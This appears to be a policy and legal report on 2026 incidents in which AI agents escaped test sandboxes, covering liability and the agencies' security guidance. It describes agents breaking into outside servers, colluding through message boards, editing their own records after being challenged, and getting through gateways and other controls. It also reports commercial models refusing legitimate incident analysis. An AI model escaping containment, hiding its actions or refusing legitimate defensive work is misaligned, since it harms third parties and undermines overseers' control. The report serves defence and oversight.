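LASST also has to show standing, the legal right to bring the case. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue if they suffer damage or loss. Hugging Face fits that description, but a law group that had nothing on the affected servers does not.

The Unfair Competition Law offers a way round this, because it lets private claimants sue over a business practice that breaks another law, including a criminal one. Since 2004, however, they have had to show that the practice caused them to lose money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an association of doctors could meet this test by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter an insurer's policy. Other organisations can do the same if they spent the resources to protect an existing mission and not just to prepare for the lawsuit.

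LASST would need evidence of that kind, such as proof that it moved staff from other projects to respond to the attack. A group that mainly litigates may struggle to separate such spending from the cost of suing. If LASST cannot show such a loss, the court could dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI broke section 502. The requirement of lost money or property applies only to private claimants, so Bonta does not have to meet it.

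### Civil claims in English law

No one is known to have sued in England over the 2026 incidents, but a claim there would raise many of the same questions. Because AI systems have no legal personality, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harm applies existing private law to the people and companies behind them. The statement does not bind judges, although they have relied on the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets.

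A company is therefore not automatically liable for an agent the way an employer is liable for an employee's civil wrongs at work. A claimant would normally have to show that the company itself was at fault.

Negligence is the most promising claim. A company that tests hacking agents with a connection to the internet can easily foresee harm to others, and a court could compare its precautions with those a careful laboratory would have taken. As in California, however, it is difficult to recover financial losses without physical damage. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors negligently cut the power to a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on other work the factory could not do while the power was off. A company would therefore have a fairly good claim if an agent had wrecked its server,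 but might recover nothing if it had only paid consultants to check for damage.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but it can be liable for civil wrongs in much the same way as a private company. The institute found that its agent had caused no real-world harm, so there is little for anyone to claim.

Trespass to goods is a claim for direct interference with somebody else's property, which arguably includes running unauthorised commands on their server. But the claimant has to show some fault. In *National Coal Board v Evans* (1951), contractors who damaged an underground cable were not liable because they had no way of knowing it was there. An operator surprised by its agent's first escape might rely on that case, but after several escapes it would be harder to argue that it could not have known of the risk.

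*Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) seems to support strict liability, which does not require fault, when an AI agent gets out of a sandbox. A mill owner built a reservoir, the water burst into a neighbour's mine, and the courts made him pay even though he had not been careless himself. Under this principle, someone who keeps a dangerous thing on their land is responsible if it escapes and does damage.

But the resemblance is mostly verbal. Later judges have limited the rule to unusual uses of land and to damage to a neighbour's land or interests in it. A break-in at a distant data centre doesn't fit well within either limit. It is also doubtful that anything escaped in the sense the rule requires, since OpenAI's models stayed on its own computers and sent instructions to other people's. Parliament could create strict liability for dangerous AI tests, but a judge is unlikely to do so by extending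 this rule.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC could bring a case like California's on behalf of the whole country. Federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC has for years used that law against companies that promised to protect customers' data and did not. The FTC would not have to prove that OpenAI intended a break-in or even meant to mislead anyone.

Deception is again the simpler theory, because the FTC could compare OpenAI's public promises about monitoring and secure testing with what happened. To show unfairness, the FTC would have to prove that OpenAI's testing caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. Consumers could not have protected Hugging Face's servers, but it would be harder to prove that the attack injured them, because the agents accessed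 only a few customer datasets and did not affect the models and applications that the public uses.

One advantage of a federal order over 50 state cases is that it would give OpenAI a single set of requirements. FTC orders also often last 20 years and include regular outside assessments. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law, only for breaking an order or rule already in place. Its orders must also be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical-testing company, to run a reasonable data-security programme, because it did not specify what the company had to do.

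Politics may matter more than any of this, because the FTC's chairman helps lead President Trump's AI task force and the administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

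## Cybersecurity guidance from national agencies

National cybersecurity agencies were publishing advice on AI agents before the July break-ins. They wrote it mostly for organisations that use agents in their ordinary work, and nearly all of it is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices specifically for laboratories that test dangerous models.

### Advice from before the break-ins

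The main early document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which creates no legal duties. Six agencies from five countries wrote it: the Australian directorate, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the US, and the national cyber centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

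The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad access, and to extend their freedom gradually. The guidance's chapters on design and development are for companies that build agents as products, and those on deployment and operation are for companies that sell or run them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in an article that New Business reprinted, telling organisations to start small and to plan for losing control of an agent.

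The six agencies foresaw some of what happened in July. They warned about "specification gaming", in which an agent meets its goal through a loophole. In their example, an agent that has to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They also warned that agents may behave differently during tests and may hide their actions. But they treated the sandbox mainly as a safe place to observe an agent before deployment. They recommended checking whether agents can get past communication barriers, but gave little advice on keeping a capable agent inside the sandbox.

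Other governments have also published voluntary advice. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, under which organisations should limit risks before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls, and teach users their responsibilities. In August 2025, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, jointly published design principles for systems built on language models and recommended against letting such systems run without human oversight. On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) added a section on agents to its technical standard for government bodies.

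NIST was at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its AI centre asked the public for information on securing agents. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) was a response from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In February, NIST launched an initiative on agent standards and published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. The concept paper proposed a project and asked for comments, but did not set a standard.

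### Advice issued in response

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice about the incident for businesses and government bodies considering adopting agents. The attack resulted from a failed test by OpenAI, and the directorate stressed that the company had deliberately left some safeguards off and that this did not reflect normal use. Its recommendations were largely those of the May guidance, including minimal permissions, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and isolation.

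The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued its next reminder in August, after an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the directorate advised individuals to keep a human reviewing what agents do, especially when other people use the same service. It also advised companies with online services to expect agents to find and exploit flaws quickly.

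GovTech Review reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs also issued a mandatory direction to government bodies after the Medicare break-in. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* explains that the head of each body must comply with such directions. Earlier directions banned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products from government devices and ordered urgent updates to Cisco networking equipment. The directions do not bind AI developers, so this one could make agencies harder to break into but could not change how OpenAI runs its tests.

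### The October practices for laboratories

Guidance from national agencies focuses on organisations that adopt agents. The main exception is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that this guidance applies especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, which describes most of the models in the 2026 break-ins.

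The practices cover five stages, and each stage matches something that went wrong in 2026.

| Stage | What laboratories should do | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place and get staff ready | Anthropic's prompts set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors | OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare break-in |
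| Respond | Keep evidence and shut down unwanted activity | OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue in June |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting | OpenAI restarted its tests in July, and agents escaped again the next day |
| Report | Work with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public | OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in |

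Some of the detailed advice is just as closely tied to the incidents. Laboratories should discard infrastructure after one use and limit communication between agents, which would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to build their message boards. They should also give outsiders a way to report a misbehaving agent, which Hugging Face could have used if it had known whose agents it was fighting.

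*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives, once they know the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies also encourage companies to use independent auditors, which six companies had already promised to do under the White House accord.

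The agencies define an "SI control incident" ("SI" stands for super intelligence, meaning AI) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unauthorised payments and messages can count. An incident need not involve hacking, cause an injury or affect an outsider. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, because the attacker instructed it.

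The agencies' definition of an incident is far wider than California's definition of a critical safety incident. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare break-in and the agents' takeover of Artifactory inside OpenAI's own network. They also define a near miss, in which an agent came close to causing such an incident. A legislature that wanted a broader reporting duty could use both definitions, but it would first need a way to rank incidents by severity. The agencies have left that for future work.

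Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies included working with affected parties among the ten practices, but the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot make a laboratory follow them. The document's main readers are also the organisations whose agents might break in.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists updated incident-response guidelines and new resources for model developers as future work. These ideas came from a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

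### The recommended measures

Both the May guidance and the October practices rely heavily on ordinary computer security. The agencies ask organisations to manage agents within their existing security systems instead of treating AI as a separate subject. Seven measures matter most for an agent that might break into computer systems.

#### A separate identity for each agent

An organisation gives every agent its own cryptographic key or certificate, much as it gives each employee a login, and keeps a register of the agents and what each may do. Its systems block any agent not on the register. If one agent misbehaves, staff can identify it and cut it off without stopping the others. Many of OpenAI's agents shared a single login for Artifactory, which made it harder to identify and cut off individual agents.

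The register of agents may change by the minute, because agents can create further agents to handle parts of a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want organisations to compare the register regularly with the agents actually running.

#### The least access that the task needs

The May guidance illustrates this measure with a company that lets an agent approve purchases and, for convenience, gives it wide access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool used by the agent gains all that access and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because these actions appear to come from a trusted agent.

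Narrower access would limit the damage from an attacker or the agent's own bad decisions. However, somebody has to work out in advance what access each task requires. That is fairly easy for an agent that sorts invoices and much harder for one that researches an open question.

#### Credentials that expire

The agencies recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with temporary ones that expire when the job is done, so a stolen or forgotten credential soon becomes useless. For the most sensitive actions, an agent should get a new credential only when it needs one.

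The organisation needs a reliable service to issue these credentials, because agents stop working if the service fails. Expiry also does not prevent an agent from misusing a credential that is still valid.

#### Limits on outgoing connections

In October, authors from NIST, NSA and CISA recommended restricting agents, where possible, to a strict allowlist of permitted destinations and blocking everything else. Any connection an agent needs should pass through a gateway that staff monitor. These measures keep agents away from third parties' systems and make it harder for them to send out stolen data.

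An allowlist makes an agent less useful for research, since the answer may be on a site that nobody thought to include. An agent can also attack the gateway, which is itself software. OpenAI used Artifactory as a similar gateway, and its agents got out through it.

#### Human approval for consequential actions

Under the May guidance, the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Examples of these actions include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting important records. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

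Approval is most valuable for irreversible actions. The gym customer would probably have kept their place on the waiting list if the assistant had been required to ask first. But requiring approval removes much of the time an agent saves, and the agencies concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. People who have approved hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them. Singapore's framework warns about this tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right.

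#### Logs that the agent cannot edit

The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs. This makes a break-in harder to hide and easier to reconstruct, though it does not prevent one. The UK AI Security Institute's agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub after someone challenged it. The law firm Lowenstein cites this as a reason to keep independent records that nobody can alter.

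Lowenstein suggests a test in which an organisation picks one important task that an agent performs and tries to establish, from records alone, what instructions the agent had, which credentials it used, whom it contacted and which actions needed approval. The organisation should also check whether those records would still exist after 90 days.

The records AI agents leave can be enormous, and the six agencies warn that the agents' long chains of reasoning make the logs repetitive and useful signals hard to find. METR had this problem at OpenAI.

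#### A tested way to stop the agent

The October practices say that laboratories should be able to block, contain or shut down an agent quickly, and should hold drills. The May guidance adds that organisations should be able to restore a system to an earlier, working state.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) advises organisations to assume that incidents are inevitable and to improve their ability to observe and contain AI systems. It warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than it needs to. Stopping an agent can leave a job half finished and interrupt work that was going well.

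### Whether these measures would have stopped the 2026 incidents

The table gives a judgement on whether each measure would have interrupted the main incidents, based on their known causes.

| Measure | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | Claude's break-ins during exercises | The UK institute's agent on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | No, but staff could have traced agents sooner | No; it did not log in | No | No; it invented identities of its own |
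| Least access | Partly; a shared service gave them a way out | Possibly, if it could only read published pages | Yes, if it covered the network connection | Yes, if it could read GitHub but not post |
| Expiring credentials | Partly; the logins they found might have expired | No; it needed no password | Partly; Claude used credentials it found | No |
| Limits on outgoing connections | No; OpenAI had limits and the agents broke through | Probably not; the portal was an obvious source for the task | Yes | Yes, but the test was meant to include the internet |
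| Human approval | Unlikely; they used routes that nobody was supervising | Possibly, if a reviewer had spotted the commands | Yes for the malicious package; less clear for the rest | Yes, for its posts and messages |
| Logs it cannot edit | No | No | No | No |
| A tested way to stop it | Yes, if staff had used it after the June alert | No; nobody noticed in time | No; nobody noticed in time | It cut the incident short after three days |

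Anthropic's break-ins would have been the easiest to prevent, because somebody only had to check that the test machines were offline. The Medicare break-in is the hardest case, because an agent researching spending on medicines had a good reason to visit a government website that publishes those figures. A sensible allowlist would probably have included the site. Services Australia could have prevented the break-in by fixing the flaw in its server.

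Lowenstein warns that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents as one kind of failure would lead to the wrong remedy. OpenAI already had the measure that would have prevented Anthropic's incident, but its barrier had a flaw and its agents were good at finding flaws. Authors from NIST, NSA and CISA therefore tell laboratories to design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, which in practice means putting a second barrier behind the first.

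A way to stop an agent helps only once somebody notices a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to discover some of their break-ins, so live monitoring, which the agencies recommend in both documents, would probably have made more difference than several of the seven measures.

### Defending against an agent

#### When AI models refuse to help

HSF Kramer explains that the commercial models that refused to analyse the attack for Hugging Face could not tell an investigator from an attacker, since both submit the same malicious code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, on its systems. A company that sends such material to an outside AI provider may be disclosing personal data a second time, possibly to another country.

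Hugging Face concluded that organisations should choose and vet a capable model before they need one. It told the AI providers about the refusals but did not argue for removing their filters. Its advice is sensible for a technology company, but a small business or a local hospital may have neither the hardware nor the staff to run a large model. Developers could help by verifying security teams' identities in advance and giving them less restricted access.

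Official advice has been slow to address model refusals. The Australian Signals Directorate published its July advice eight days after Hugging Face described the refusals. The agency called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders but gave no guidance on what to do when a model refuses.

#### Basic security and faster containment

The Australian government has told its agencies that they do not need the most advanced AI models to defend themselves. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, a policy advisory from the Department of Home Affairs warned that AI was cutting the time an attack takes from days to hours, and said agencies should respond by fixing long-neglected security basics.

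There is good evidence that basic security helps against attacks that use AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with stolen credentials because they had weak passwords and no second login check. Claude likewise used well-known techniques in one of its break-ins. But basic security mainly helps keep attackers out. It would not have helped Hugging Face read thousands of commands after it was attacked, and a capable model is valuable for that task.

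Speed also matters once an agent is inside a system. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in less than half the time that Services Australia took to open OpenAI's email. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had found intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. The agency urged tighter access controls and authorisation in advance, which presumably means deciding beforehand who may disconnect a system so that responders do not have to seek approval during an intrusion.

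### How far organisations follow the advice

No agency appears to have published figures on how many organisations follow its guidance on agents, and the available evidence is not encouraging. In the May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. But they also say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". Many organisations had evidently gone beyond low-risk tasks before the agencies gave any advice.

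Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on cyber incidents, writes in *Thought for the week* (2026) that many organisations have tested plans for ransomware and data theft, but few have updated them for AI. This is his impression rather than a survey finding, though it fits Services Australia's slow response to OpenAI's email.

In October, the three US agencies cautioned AI laboratories against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Johnson reports that METR's Chris Painter had recently told Congress that leading companies did almost exactly that, because their agents produce too much data for people to read. To follow the advice, a laboratory would have to hire many more reviewers, run fewer agents, or find automatic checks that do not depend on a language model's judgement.

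Laboratories have adopted some of the recommended measures, but not necessarily because of the guidance. In response to what its own agents had done, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations by 9 October, a week before the US agencies recommended strict limits on network access.
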